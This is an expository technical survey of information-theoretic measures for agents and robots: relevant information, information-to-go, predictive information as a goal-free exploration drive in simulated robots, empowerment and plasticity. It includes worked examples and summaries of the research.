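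Polani, Martinetz and Kim (2001), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for the Quantification of Relevance*, introduced the measure, and Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues (2006), in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, gave it its present form. The agent observes the state e of its environment, which includes its own position, and takes action a with probability π(a | e). These probabilities are its policy. Q(e, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state e and follows its policy from then on. Relevant information is then

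min I(E; A), over policies whose average Q reaches a chosen level

The mutual information between states and actions is zero for any policy that is the same in every state, even a random one. *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information* (2014) adds that, because mutual information is symmetric, the least information an agent needs about the environment to achieve its goal is also the least its actions must contain about the environment. Someone watching the actions could therefore learn about the environment.

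In the 2001 version, the agent chose with equal probability among all the best actions in its current state, which could overstate the information required. Suppose two states are equally common. In one, only action 1 is best, and in the other, actions 1 and 2 are equally good. Choosing between them with equal probability in the second state makes I(E; A) equal to 0.311 bits, but an agent that always takes action 1 does just as well with no information.

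The 2001 version also treated small differences in value the same as large ones. Polani and colleagues give the example of a quiz show in which one door hides 100,000 units of money and the other hides nothing. Picking the better door takes 1 bit. It still takes 1 bit if the second door hides 99,999 units, although the choice then hardly matters. The 2006 version avoids both problems by finding the policy that needs the least information to reach a required level of performance, which the researcher can set below the maximum.

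### Trading value for information

To find the cheapest policy, the researcher combines the two aims and minimises

I(E; A) − β × (average Q)

The number β sets how much information the agent will use to gain one more unit of value. When β is very large, the agent uses as much information as it needs to get the best result. When β is zero, value doesn't count and the agent ignores its state.

Suppose the values Q are fixed and information is in natural units (nats). The probabilities π(a | e) must add up to 1 in each state, which contributes a constant λ(e). Setting the derivative with respect to π(a | e) to zero, and dividing by p(e), gives

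ln [π(a | e) / p(a)] − β Q(e, a) + λ(e) = 0

Here p(a) = Σ p(e) π(a | e) is how often the agent takes action a overall. It also changes with the policy, but the extra terms cancel. Rearranging gives the trade-off policy:

π(a | e) = p(a) exp(β Q(e, a)) / Z(e)

where Z(e) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts from its overall habits, p(a), and shifts towards actions that are more valuable in its current state. In the quiz show, let 100,000 units of money count as a value of 1, and let β be ln 9, or about 2.2. If the other door is empty, the contestant picks the right door nine times in ten and uses 0.531 bits. If it hides 99,999, the contestant picks almost at random and uses less than a billionth of a bit.

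The factor p(a) makes rare situations harder to handle. Suppose a target appears on the left 80% of the time and on the right 20% of the time, and a correct response has a value of 1. With the same β, the agent responds correctly to 98% of left targets but only 56% of right targets. *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck* (2024) applies these information-limited policies to human movement, where people tend to drift towards movements they have made often.

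The formula for π needs p(a), which in turn depends on π. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method in information theory, solves this by alternating between them:

1. Guess the overall frequencies p(a).
2. Calculate the policy π(a | e) from the formula.
3. Calculate new frequencies p(a) from that policy, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

In the example with two states, a starting guess of one half for action 2 gives the 2001 policy in the first round. If β is very large, the probability of action 2 in the second state then halves every round, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, and the information falls towards zero. *An information-theoretic on-line update principle for perception-action coupling* (2018) notes that the method always reaches the best solution for fixed values, provided the first guess doesn't rule out any action the solution uses. An action whose probability starts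 at zero stays at zero, because the formula multiplies by p(a).

When a task takes several steps, the values aren't fixed, because the reward that follows an action depends on what the agent does later. Polani and colleagues therefore add a step that recalculates Q from the current policy in each round. The procedure settled on a single solution in every example they tried, but they had no proof that it always would.

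The method was tested on a simulated colony that reproduces if it reaches 100 cells. At each step the colony invests some of its cells in growth. The invested cells double with probability 0.4 and otherwise die, while a fixed proportion of the remaining cells is lost (half in one version). The best strategy in that version used 4.84 bits about the colony's size and succeeded 28% of the time. Accepting a success rate one percentage point lower reduced the information to 1.73 bits, and a strategy with almost no information still succeeded 20% of the time. A figure for relevant information is therefore hard to interpret without the level of performance it refers to.

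### A corridor with five cells

Simple examples show what relevant information depends on. Suppose an agent is equally likely to start in any of five cells in a row and can move left or right. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is, and the task ends when it reaches the goal. The calculation weights each cell equally.

If the goal is at the right end, an agent that always goes right takes the shortest route from every cell. It never needs to know where it is, so the relevant information is 0 bits.

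If the goal is in the middle, the agent must go right from the two cells on the left and left from the two cells on the right. In the middle cell either move is equally good. The formula makes the agent follow its overall habits there, which by symmetry means tossing a coin. Its overall uncertainty about its next move is then 1 bit, and the uncertainty left once it knows its cell is 1 bit in one cell out of five:

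I(E; A) = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 bits

Always going right in the middle cell would be just as good for reaching the goal but would raise the information to 0.971 bits.

The information a goal requires can also change when the route stays the same. Suppose the goal is at the right end, but the second and fourth cells have swapped controls, so that pressing "left" there moves the agent right. The agent now has to distinguish these cells from the others, and the minimum information rises from 0 to 0.8 bits. The table compares the three cases. A blind agent gets no information about its cell and uses the best fixed mixture of moves.

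| Goal and controls | Average steps, best policy | Information needed (bits) | Average steps, blind agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right end, normal controls | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Middle, normal controls | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Right end, swapped in two cells | 2 | 0.8 | 11.7 |

Polani (2011), in *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, found the same pattern on an 11-by-11 grid with moves in four directions. With the goal in the top right corner, the best policy took about 10 steps on average and needed only 0.166 bits per step. North and east are equally good moves almost everywhere, and only the 20 cells along the two walls leading to the goal require a particular move. A blind agent that chose north or east at random still arrived in about 14.5 steps, because the walls guided it into the corner. Moving the goal to the centre shortened the average route to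 5.5 steps, but the information needed rose to 1.17 bits and a blind agent took about 205 steps.

Polani then returned the goal to the corner and shuffled the four controls separately in each cell. The shortest routes were as short as before and the agent's path would have looked the same to an observer, but the agent now needed more than 1.1 bits per step.

The amount of information a goal requires therefore depends on how well the task, the agent's body and the world fit together. An agent can reach its goal perfectly with no information if its surroundings guide it there or if the same behavior works everywhere. A high requirement can result from awkward controls, so it isn't evidence of a more capable agent or a more demanding goal.

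A particular agent may also use more information than its task requires. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) estimates I(state; action) in agents that have learned a task by trial and error. The policies are deterministic, meaning that each state always leads to the same action, so the estimate is the entropy of the actions. This gives an upper limit on the information needed for the agent's level of performance. In the corridor with the goal in the middle, a deterministic agent can't choose actions at random, so it uses at least 0.971 bits although the task needs only 0.8. For continuous actions, the estimate also depends on how finely the researcher divides them into bins.

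### Information over a whole course of action

Relevant information is an average for single decisions, but a decision can also affect how much information an agent will need later. Tishby and Polani (2011), in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, extended the calculation to the whole future. Their measure, information-to-go, compares the future that follows a given state and action with a baseline in which every later state and action is independent of the others. With e′ as the next state and a′ as the next action, it is

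J(e, a) = average of { log₂ [p(e′ | e, a) / p̂(e′)] + log₂ [π(a′ | e′) / p̂(a′)] + J(e′, a′) }

The baseline p̂(e′) treats all states as equally likely, and p̂(a′) is how often the policy would choose each action in that case. The first term is the information processed by the environment, which is high when an action makes the next state predictable. The second is the information the agent needs for its next decision. The third is the total itself, starting one step later, so the total can be computed one step at a time, as standard methods do for rewards.

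The trade-off policy keeps its form, except that the information still to come counts against each action:

π(a | e) = p̂(a) exp(β Q(e, a) − J(e, a)) / Z(e)

with J in nats. In a simulated maze in which every step cost one point, the agent wandered almost at random when β was small and took shorter routes as β increased. At very large β it took a shortest route and, if there were several, the one with the least information-to-go.

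*A space of goals* (2021) describes relevant information as essentially the single-decision version of information-to-go. The two can give very different values because information-to-go also counts the environment's processing, which makes it a poor guide to how much an agent has to know. In the corridor with the goal at the right end, an agent that always goes right needs no information for its decisions. But each move makes one of the five cells certain, which counts as log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of processing by the environment. Over the four moves from the left end, this adds up to 9.3 bits if the count stops at the goal.

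van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, kept the long view but counted only the agent's part. For each state, they added the information used in the current decision to the expected total for all later ones. They also objected to giving every state equal weight, since an agent's policy determines which states it visits.

In the simulation, an agent had to cross a 40-by-17 grid from west to east, jumping north-east, east or south-east. One good route was over land, where every jump landed as intended. Two others were over lily pads, where half the jumps landed one cell too far north or south. Landing in the water carried ten times the penalty of an ordinary jump. The routes were equally fast, but on the lily pads the agent had to know exactly where it was to avoid the water.

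The original method weighted every state equally and calculated that its best policy used 0.86 bits of information per step. Based on the states the agent actually visited, the policy used 1.07 bits. At lower levels of information, the method also sometimes found that the agent performed worse when allowed more information. This cannot happen at a true minimum, because an agent can always ignore the extra information. The algorithm had stopped at solutions it could still have improved.

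Using the correct weights removed this error, but the agent was still as likely to choose the lily pads as the land in the north of the grid. Once it looked ahead, it took the land route whenever possible. This reduced the average information used from about 1.04 to 0.78 bits per step with no loss of performance, although the agent used more information in its first five steps to reach the easier route. At the lowest levels of information, however, looking ahead required slightly more information than the simpler method for the same performance. Van Dijk and Polani describe looking ahead as a heuristic.

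### Information about the goal

An agent with more than one possible goal also has to know which one it is pursuing. If G is the goal, the information about it that the agent uses in choosing an action A is I(G; A | E), conditioned on the state E because the agent already knows it. As before, the information required is the minimum of this quantity over policies that perform well enough.

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be any of the five cells in the corridor. At either end, the agent needs no information about the goal, because it can move in only one direction. In the middle cell it needs 0.8 bits. In the second and fourth cells it needs 0.65 bits, because three of the five possible goals lie in one direction and one lies in the other. The average over the five cells is 0.42 bits, whereas identifying the goal completely would take 2.32 bits.

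Van Dijk and Polani suggested that natural subgoals are places where an agent needs new information about its goal. Suppose a courier has to deliver a parcel to one of eight offices behind the same front door. The route to the door is the same for every office, so the goal information is zero along the way. If the courier then comes to three two-way junctions, they need 1 bit at each. The front door is a subgoal because the courier can head for it without knowing the office number.

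An agent that breaks up a task in this way never has to use all 3 bits at once. In *Hierarchical Behaviours*, van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv study how layered behaviour affects the amount of information an optimal agent must process, and argue that this effect helps explain why such behaviour is beneficial. However, the courier still has to remember the office number or look it up at each junction, and I(G; A | E) doesn't include the resources this takes.

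### What an observer learns from an optimal policy

The measures so far concern what an agent needs to know about its current state or its goal. A different question is how much its policy reveals about the rules of its world, meaning the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, proved that an observer who knows nothing about these rules, and then learns the agent's optimal policy, gains exactly

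n log₂ m bits

about them, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions. The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent can see the exact state, has no memory, and always takes the same action in the same state.
- The observer knows that the policy is optimal, and knows the reward it maximises. The reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state.
- Before seeing the policy, the observer considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely.

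The agent may maximise a discounted sum of rewards, a long-run average or a total over a fixed number of steps. In the last case, there must be either more than one step or some chance of starting in each state.

The proof begins by counting policies. With m actions available in each of n states, there are m^n policies. Two policies almost never perform equally well in a world with randomly chosen rules, so almost every world has a single best policy. Each policy is also best in an equal share of the possible worlds, because any world where one policy is best can be turned into a world where another is best by swapping the effects of their actions wherever the two policies differ. This swap doesn't change the volume of any set of worlds. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible worlds to one part in m^n, which gives log₂(m^n) = n log₂ m bits of information.

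With five states and two actions, there are 32 policies and the observer gains 5 bits. This is a small part of a full description of the rules, which would require 40 independent probabilities. Harwood and colleagues contrast their theorem with an earlier result that an observer can recover an approximate version of all the rules from agents that succeed at a wide range of goals.

If the optimal policy is action 1 in every state, the observer still gains 5 bits about the rules, but the agent uses 0 bits about its state in each decision. The 5 bits measure the change in the observer's beliefs, so another observer who already knew the rules would learn nothing about them from the same agent. This calculation assumes a known goal and unknown rules, whereas someone inferring a utility from behaviour usually starts from known rules.

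The five-cell corridor is an exception to the theorem, because its moves never fail and, at the goal, both moves are equally good. Worlds like this have zero probability under the observer's starting beliefs. The theorem extends to any starting beliefs that treat the actions as interchangeable in every state. An observer who expects "right" to move the agent right in every cell doesn't treat them this way, and may gain less than n log₂ m bits on average, but never more.

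Harwood and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" needed for optimal behaviour, and they make no claim about the model's form. The bound is easier to interpret as applying to whatever produced the agent. If worlds are drawn uniformly at random, a designer or learning process that reliably finds the best policy must acquire at least n log₂ m bits about each world on average. The agent may not need any of the reasoning behind the policy to follow it.

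A learner can reduce this requirement by accepting a policy that is good enough. *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that in a sufficiently complex environment, an agent may never explore enough to find the best policy. It describes agents that use lossy compression to choose a satisfactory target, which may lead them to explore differently. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much a nearly optimal policy reveals about its environment.

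β limits how much information an agent uses in each decision, not how much it learns. In an unfamiliar corridor, an agent may have to visit both ends to discover that the goal is on the right. After that, it can go right every time without knowing its own position.

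## Producing purposeful-looking robot behaviour without a goal

Relevant information is defined relative to a task, but a researcher can also give a robot no task and have it adjust its own controller to increase the predictive information in its sensor readings. Simulated robots controlled this way have rolled along, climbed over obstacles and turned back at walls without being rewarded for it. These robots are a useful test case for anyone who infers goals from behaviour.

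### Varied but predictable

No robot's records are long enough to estimate the mutual information between the entire past and future of its readings, so the experiments use a one-step version of predictive information:

I(S_{t+1}; S_t) = H(S_{t+1}) − H(S_{t+1} | S_t)

This is the formula for unconditional autonomy, with sensor readings in place of the system's state. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, call its two terms diversity and compliance. Diversity is large when the readings vary. Compliance subtracts the uncertainty about the next reading that remains once the present one is known. That uncertainty is small when the robot's movements comply with the constraints of its body and surroundings.

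Suppose a sensor reports a wheel's speed as one of four values. If the wheel is stuck, the readings have no variety and no remaining uncertainty, so the score is zero. If its speed is random at every step, the variety and the remaining uncertainty are both 2 bits, so the score is again zero. If it runs through the four speeds in a fixed order, the readings have 2 bits of variety and no remaining uncertainty, so the score is 2 bits, the maximum.

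For continuous readings, the simplest case is a sensor that keeps a fraction a of its last value and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²:

s_{t+1} = a s_t + noise

If a is between −1 and 1, the variance of the readings settles at σ²/(1 − a²). Someone who knows the present reading is uncertain only about the noise, which has variance σ². The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so

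I(S_{t+1}; S_t) = ½ log₂ [σ²/(1 − a²)] − ½ log₂ σ² = −½ log₂(1 − a²)

The formula gives 0.21 bits at a = 0.5, 1.20 bits at a = 0.9 and 2.83 bits at a = 0.99. The noise level cancels out, so a joint that barely trembles can score as high as one that swings widely. To raise the score, a controller has to move a towards 1 or −1, where disturbances take longer to fade. At 1 the variance grows without limit and the formula no longer applies. Real motors have a top speed, which prevents this growth.

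### Robots joined in a chain

*Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots* (Ay, Bertschinger, Der, Güttler and Olbrich, 2008) describes a two-wheeled robot in an arena with obstacles. A single artificial neuron controlled each wheel. The neuron received the wheel's measured speed and set its next speed, and the only parameter was the strength of this feedback. With weak feedback, a wheel comes to rest. With very strong feedback, it keeps turning the same way even when the robot hits something. Predictive information was highest when the feedback was slightly stronger than needed to keep a wheel turning in either direction, so that a collision could still reverse it. At that setting, the robot explored the arena and responded to obstacles.

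Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009), in *Higher coordination with less control*, simulated single robots and hinged chains of three or five robots in an empty arena eight metres across. In half the set-ups each wheel had its own controller, and in the other half one controller ran both wheels of a robot. The controllers could not communicate, and each received only the speed of the wheel or wheels it ran, sorted into four ranges. Each controller chose speeds at random at first. It kept a running estimate of which readings followed which actions, and adjusted its action probabilities to raise predictive information. The runs lasted a million steps, or a little over a day of simulated time.

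Predictive information rose in all six set-ups. To compare them, the researchers recalculated it for each robot from recordings with 30 speed ranges per wheel. The table gives the results in bits.

| Robots in the chain | One controller per wheel | One controller per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.01 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 2.39 | 1.70 |

The single robot with two controllers had the highest predictive information, but the chains with a controller for each wheel explored faster. The five-robot chain covered the arena soonest, followed by the three-robot chain. Ranking these robots by predictive information therefore did not rank them by how well they explored. Zahedi and colleagues warn that someone has to watch the robots to learn how their behaviour has changed when the score rises.

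The single robot scored highly partly because its wheel speeds alternated regularly, which did nothing to help it explore. As it drove straight ahead, each wheel switched between two neighbouring speed ranges, with about a 5% chance of changing direction from one of them. Whether a wheel is turning forwards or backwards can contribute at most 1 bit to the score. The alternation between faster and slower contributed most of a second bit.

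The chains, by contrast, kept going in one direction because a single controller could not turn them around while the other robots dragged its wheel along. In the three-robot chain, at least two robots, with four controllers between them, had to reverse together. A controller at full speed chose to continue in the same direction about 60% of the time, so the chance of all four reversing was roughly 0.4⁴, or 2.6% per step. At ten steps a second, that is about one reversal every four seconds. If a five-robot chain needs six controllers to reverse together, the same rough calculation gives one every 24 seconds. The chain's steady course therefore depended on its hinges, and no controller had any information about where the chain was heading.

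A single controller running both wheels scored lower than two separate controllers, even though it can do anything they can, because learning from a random start had got stuck at a worse solution. When the researchers built a single controller from the two successful wheel controllers and let it continue learning, it hardly changed, so the better solution had been available to it.

### A learning rule for a robot that keeps changing

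Estimating predictive information from long records works only if the robot's behaviour has settled down. Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, wanted robots whose behaviour would keep developing, so they derived a rule that needs only the last few readings. The derivation has six steps:

1. Take the reading from τ steps ago as given, and consider all the ways that noise could have affected the readings since then. The information that S_{t−1} gives about S_t over this short window is the time-local predictive information.
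2. Fit a predictor, s_t = ψ(s_{t−1}) + ξ_t. The function ψ combines the controller with a simple model of how actions affect readings, which the robot updates continuously. The prediction error ξ_t counts as noise.
3. Let δs be the difference between the actual readings and the path they would have followed without noise. For small errors, δs_t = L δs_{t−1} + ξ_t. The matrix L contains the derivatives of ψ, which show how strongly a small change in each reading affects each of the next ones. Subtracting a known path leaves the entropies the same, so the deviations have the same predictive information as the readings.
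4. Assume Gaussian noise. The information is then ½ log₂|Σ| − ½ log₂|D|, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the deviations, D is that of the noise, and the bars mean the determinant. For a single sensor, Σ and D are just variances.
5. Use the shortest window that gives a learning signal, τ = 2. The deviation is then one error passed through L plus one new error, so Σ = D + L D Lᵀ. With one sensor, the information is ½ log₂(1 + L²).
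6. At every step, change the controller's parameters slightly in the direction that increases this information. The step size is ε.

For the sensor in the earlier example, L equals a, and the two-step window gives 0.16 bits at a = 0.5 and 0.43 bits at a = 0.9. Longer windows add the terms L⁴, L⁶ and so on inside the logarithm, and the values approach the 0.21 and 1.20 bits found earlier.

In the sixth step, Martius and colleagues treat the noise D as independent of the controller, so the rule only increases Σ. The rule makes the robot more sensitive to small disturbances but does not directly reward predictability. They justify this because such simple controllers usually produce predictable movements anyway.

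With one neuron, the rule is short enough to follow by hand. Let the neuron's output be y = tanh(Cs + h), where s is the reading, C is the feedback strength and h is a bias towards one direction. The function tanh keeps the output between −1 and 1. If the next reading is this output plus noise, then L = C(1 − y²), and differentiating the information (in nats) gives

ΔC = εγ [1/(2C) − s y]
Δh = −εγ y

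where γ = 2L²/(1 + L²). The term 1/(2C) strengthens the feedback, and the term s y weakens it when the reading and output are both large. Without this second effect the neuron would end up stuck at full output, where it could no longer respond to anything.

When the output is positive, the bias h falls until the output turns negative, and then h rises until the output turns positive again. In the simulations, C settled at around 1.2, where a bias of only about 0.06 in the opposite direction is enough to flip the output. The neuron therefore keeps switching direction without any random numbers or outside signal. The time-local predictive information climbs before each flip and then drops, so the system never settles at a maximum.

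### A rolling ring and a humanoid

Martius and colleagues tested the rule on two simulated robots. The first, the ARMBAND, was a flexible ring with 18 motorised joints. Each joint had its own neuron, which received only that joint's position. The motors were too weak to hold the ring in a circle, so it sagged and could not simply roll away.

With C and h fixed, the ring hardly moved at any setting the researchers tried. Once h could change quickly enough, the joints moved in coordination and the ring rolled. It climbed over an obstacle and reversed when it hit a wall. Setting ε to zero stopped the ring and restoring it started the ring rolling again, which shows that the continuing parameter changes caused the movement. Another researcher had earlier evolved controllers that rolled the ARMBAND in a chosen direction, but this required many generations and a score designed for the task.

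The second robot was a humanoid with 17 joints, all run by one controller that received only the joint angles. The researchers placed it on flat ground, hung it from a bungee cord, attached it to a high bar and put it in a narrow pit. They ran each case for 40 simulated minutes from three slightly different starting poses. Every run started with the same controller parameters, but the researchers could group the runs by environment by comparing the parameters during the runs. The pit, which restricted movement most, produced the most distinctive parameters.

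Over short periods, a few combinations of joint movements accounted for 95% of the variation in the humanoid's joint angles. Over longer periods the number rose, because the robot moved from one coordinated pattern to another and sometimes returned to an earlier one. With ε set to zero, its behaviour was less varied. Random motor commands produced the most variety, but without the coordination.

### Adding a task

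If a robot explores well by itself, it might also learn tasks faster. Zahedi, Martius and Ay tested this in three simulated tasks by adding predictive information to an ordinary task reward.

In the first, a cart had to swing a pole upright and balance it, and was rewarded only when the pole was within 5° of vertical. Adding a small predictive information term to the reward sped up early learning, but the advantage later shrank or disappeared, and at the largest weight the cart did worse than without the term. The researchers did not consider the overall benefit significant. Adding only the variety term, H(S_t), helped at every weight they tried. They suspect that the predictability term only held back exploration, because the pole's motion was already almost completely predictable.

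The second task was walking with six legs, using a controller and reward that already worked well. Predictive information made no noticeable difference.

In the third, a six-legged robot had to climb out of a walled enclosure and received no task reward until it was outside. Its controller had 156 adjustable parameters and no built-in knowledge of how to walk. The table shows roughly how many rounds of learning the robot needed to escape reliably, with predictive information weighted at 1% of the maximum task reward.

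| Wall height | Task reward alone | With predictive information |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 | 250 |
| 10 cm | 1,100 | 350 |
| 20 cm | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The benefit was largest where random attempts were least likely to earn any reward. But after long training, the robots with the extra drive did no better than the others and sometimes did worse. Variety alone worked about as well as predictive information in this task. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that adding the one-step measure to a reward in this way is generally a bad idea, and suggest reducing its weight as learning progresses.

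The two aims can conflict, which explains the final losses. A perfectly balanced pole gives almost constant readings, which have almost no predictive information, so a robot that pursues its goal skilfully can score close to zero.

### What depends on the body and the sensors

The learning rule had no description of the ring or the humanoid, but the behaviour depended heavily on their bodies. The same neurons that roll a ring would do something else in a different body. This dependence helps exploration, because the robot tries movements its body can make. It also means that much of the coordination an observer sees may come from the body's mechanics.

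Someone also has to choose the sensors and how finely to divide their readings. The robot chains coordinated less well when the researchers divided speeds into more than eight ranges instead of four. In the six-legged robots, calculating predictive information for all 12 joint sensors together took too much computation, so the researchers summed it over 20 randomly chosen pairs of sensors, out of 66 possible pairs. Patterns that appear only across three or more joints could therefore go unrewarded.

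*Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction (2020)* used predictive information to generate a robot's behaviour, and points out that this method doesn't require anyone to define what the sensor readings mean. However, predictive information doesn't favour one regular pattern over another. If a robot could fall over in a varied and predictable way, it would be rewarded for this as much as for walking.

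In *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, Shah and Tiomkin (2026) object to drives based on mutual information because the designer has to pick the variables. Their alternative rewards a robot for entering states where small disturbances would grow quickly if it did not correct them. This resembles the way Martius and colleagues' rule makes a robot more sensitive, but Shah and Tiomkin's reward uses the growth rate of disturbances directly.

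In one simulation, a humanoid figure hung upside down with its feet fixed in place. With no reward for height, it swung itself up and balanced. On a scale where 0 is hanging and 1 is fully upright, its head height averaged 0.93 near the end of the runs. The best of the six other drives in the comparison reached 0.51, though predictive information was not among them. The method needs a simulator that can calculate how each small change affects the next state, and someone still has to decide what the simulator includes.

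Homeokinesis, an older principle that also balances sensitivity and predictability, is an even closer relative. For a single neuron, it gives the same rule as time-local predictive information, apart from the speed of the changes. *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (Le Goff, Smith and Hart, 2026) uses it to test newly generated robot bodies. It can make almost any combination of wheels and joints move within a single trial, so the designs don't each need a separately trained controller. The controller has no target, but the search over designs favours bodies that visit more of the arena. An observer who saw only the winning designs might attribute the search's goal to their controllers.

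Many other current drives treat unpredictability differently from predictive information. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (2026)* distinguishes drives based on a predictive model from those that reward variety whether or not it is predictable. Predictive information takes both variety and predictability into account. *Learning to See through Action (2026)* describes a robot whose curiosity comes from the errors of its vision and world models. A robot that seeks large errors may keep watching a television that shows only static, because its predictions never improve. A robot driven by predictive information would gain nothing from watching static, which has none.

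### Whether the drive is a goal

Martius and colleagues call their method "goal-free exploration", but they also ask whether a robot can develop skills when its "sole objective" is to keep learning more about its own body and how it affects its surroundings, and both descriptions are defensible.

The behaviour can be called goal-free because nothing in the ring's controllers represents a destination, an obstacle or even the act of rolling. Each neuron uses its own joint's position, a few parameters and a simple model of how the joint responds. The rule calculates only which way to change the parameters, not how much predictive information the robot has. Martius and colleagues avoid calling this learning because the robot never arrives at a final behaviour.

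However, the rule comes from a quantity that the designers chose to maximise. Chen and Prokopenko classify predictive information as an intrinsic utility and write it as an objective function for choosing policies. Zahedi and colleagues' paper on task rewards defines a drive as a kind of reward function, so by their definition a robot with a drive still has something to maximise. This reward function doesn't depend on any particular task and uses only the robot's own sensor, controller and motor signals, whereas a task reward can also use facts about the world that the robot can't access.

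If predictive information is a goal, it is an unusual one, because no single reading has a fixed value. A wheel that always turns forwards scores zero, as does one that always turns backwards. A wheel that alternates between long periods of each, in equal proportions, scores nearly 1 bit. A fixed reward for each reading could not reproduce these scores, because it would give the alternating wheel the average of the other two. An observer who tests only goals such as "reach the far side" or "keep moving forwards" would therefore miss the quantity the robot was designed to increase.

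The most defensible position is that the designers gave the robot an objective, but the robot doesn't represent it and has no goal of getting anywhere. This affects what an observer should conclude from watching the ring climb over an obstacle. If the ring were trying to reach the other side, a higher obstacle should make it try harder or look for a way round, but when it met a wall it couldn't climb, it rolled back the way it had come.

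## Measuring what an agent can control and what influences it

Empowerment depends on what a robot could do, rather than on what it does, as predictive information does, so a robot that sits still can have as much empowerment as one that uses its freedom. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a utility function that nobody would have to redesign for each new task or body. Their examples include money, social status and mobility in board games, which are useful even to someone who doesn't yet know what to do with them.

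### Counting an agent's options

Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing a sequence of n actions, and receives it through its own sensors after the last one. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that any way of choosing the actions could get through:

Emp = max I(A_t, …, A_{t+n−1}; S_{t+n}), over all distributions of action sequences

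If every action has a certain outcome, the actions determine the reading, and the mutual information is simply the entropy of the reading. This is highest when the agent makes all the readings it can reach equally likely, so

Emp = log₂ (number of distinguishable readings within reach)

Suppose an agent on an open grid can move to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. It can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In five steps on the open grid, it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits.

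Counting outcomes isn't enough when actions are unreliable. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp half the time, and the lamp never lights otherwise. An agent that presses at half the steps transmits h(0.25) − 0.5 = 0.311 bits per step. Pressing at two steps in five gives the maximum, h(0.2) − 0.4 = 0.322 bits, which is the agent's empowerment. In larger problems, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best mixture of actions.

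The agent has this empowerment even if it doesn't choose its actions this way. In the five-cell corridor, an agent that always goes right has an empowerment of 1 bit in every cell, because going left would have taken it to a different cell.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push. Near the box, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could choose both its own final position and the box's. When the sensor didn't register the box, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent could still push the box. Similarly, someone who unknowingly spreads a disease has a large effect on the world, but this adds nothing to their empowerment.

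Some researchers use empowerment as a drive, so that an agent seeks out places where it has many options. Salge and colleagues point out that such an agent isn't curious, because it can be satisfied with knowing little about the world as long as its empowerment is high. They also hypothesise that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, but they don't consider the evidence conclusive.

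### Plasticity

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure the reverse influence, from an agent's observations to its actions. They build on directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. If the agent acts at each step and then receives a reading, the directed information from readings to actions over n steps is

I(S → A) = Σ I(A_t; S_1, …, S_{t−1} | A_1, …, A_{t−1})

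Each term measures how much past readings improve a prediction of the next action that already uses the earlier actions. Plasticity is the highest value of this sum over a chosen set of environments, which may contain only one. Abel and colleagues generalise the formula so that an analyst can choose any two stretches of time and measure, for example, how much one day's readings influence the following week's actions.

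The influence in the other direction is

I(A → S) = Σ I(S_t; A_1, …, A_t | S_1, …, S_{t−1})

and its maximum over a set of possible agents is empowerment. The two definitions are mirror images, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. When Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's influence on Bob is Bob's plasticity.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge the odd consequence that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment. The agent's past actions determine its readings there, so the readings add no information for someone who already knows those actions. A robot vacuum cleaner that steers around the furniture in an unchanging room therefore has no plasticity. Testing it in a thousand unchanging rooms and taking the highest value wouldn't help, because every room would give zero. The analyst would have to draw the room at random and treat the draw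 as part of the environment.

### Why an agent can't maximise both

The two influences add up to the mutual information between the whole sequence of actions and the whole sequence of readings:

I(A → S) + I(S → A) = I(A_1, …, A_n; S_1, …, S_n)

This total can't exceed the entropy of either sequence. For an agent with only two possible actions, the two influences therefore add up to at most 1 bit per step. Abel and colleagues show that either influence can reach the limit alone, which leaves the other at zero. *Prediction and Empowerment* adds that if all the dependence between actions and readings passes through an interface that carries b bits, the total can't exceed b bits.

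Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss sets the light. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely. If the lever sets the light half the time in the middle room and the coin sets it otherwise, the light matches the mouse's choice three times in four. The choices can then carry at most 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits per step into the light. The other 0.811 bits are new information the mouse could respond to. A mouse that stays in the room it fully controls will never detect changes in the coin's bias.

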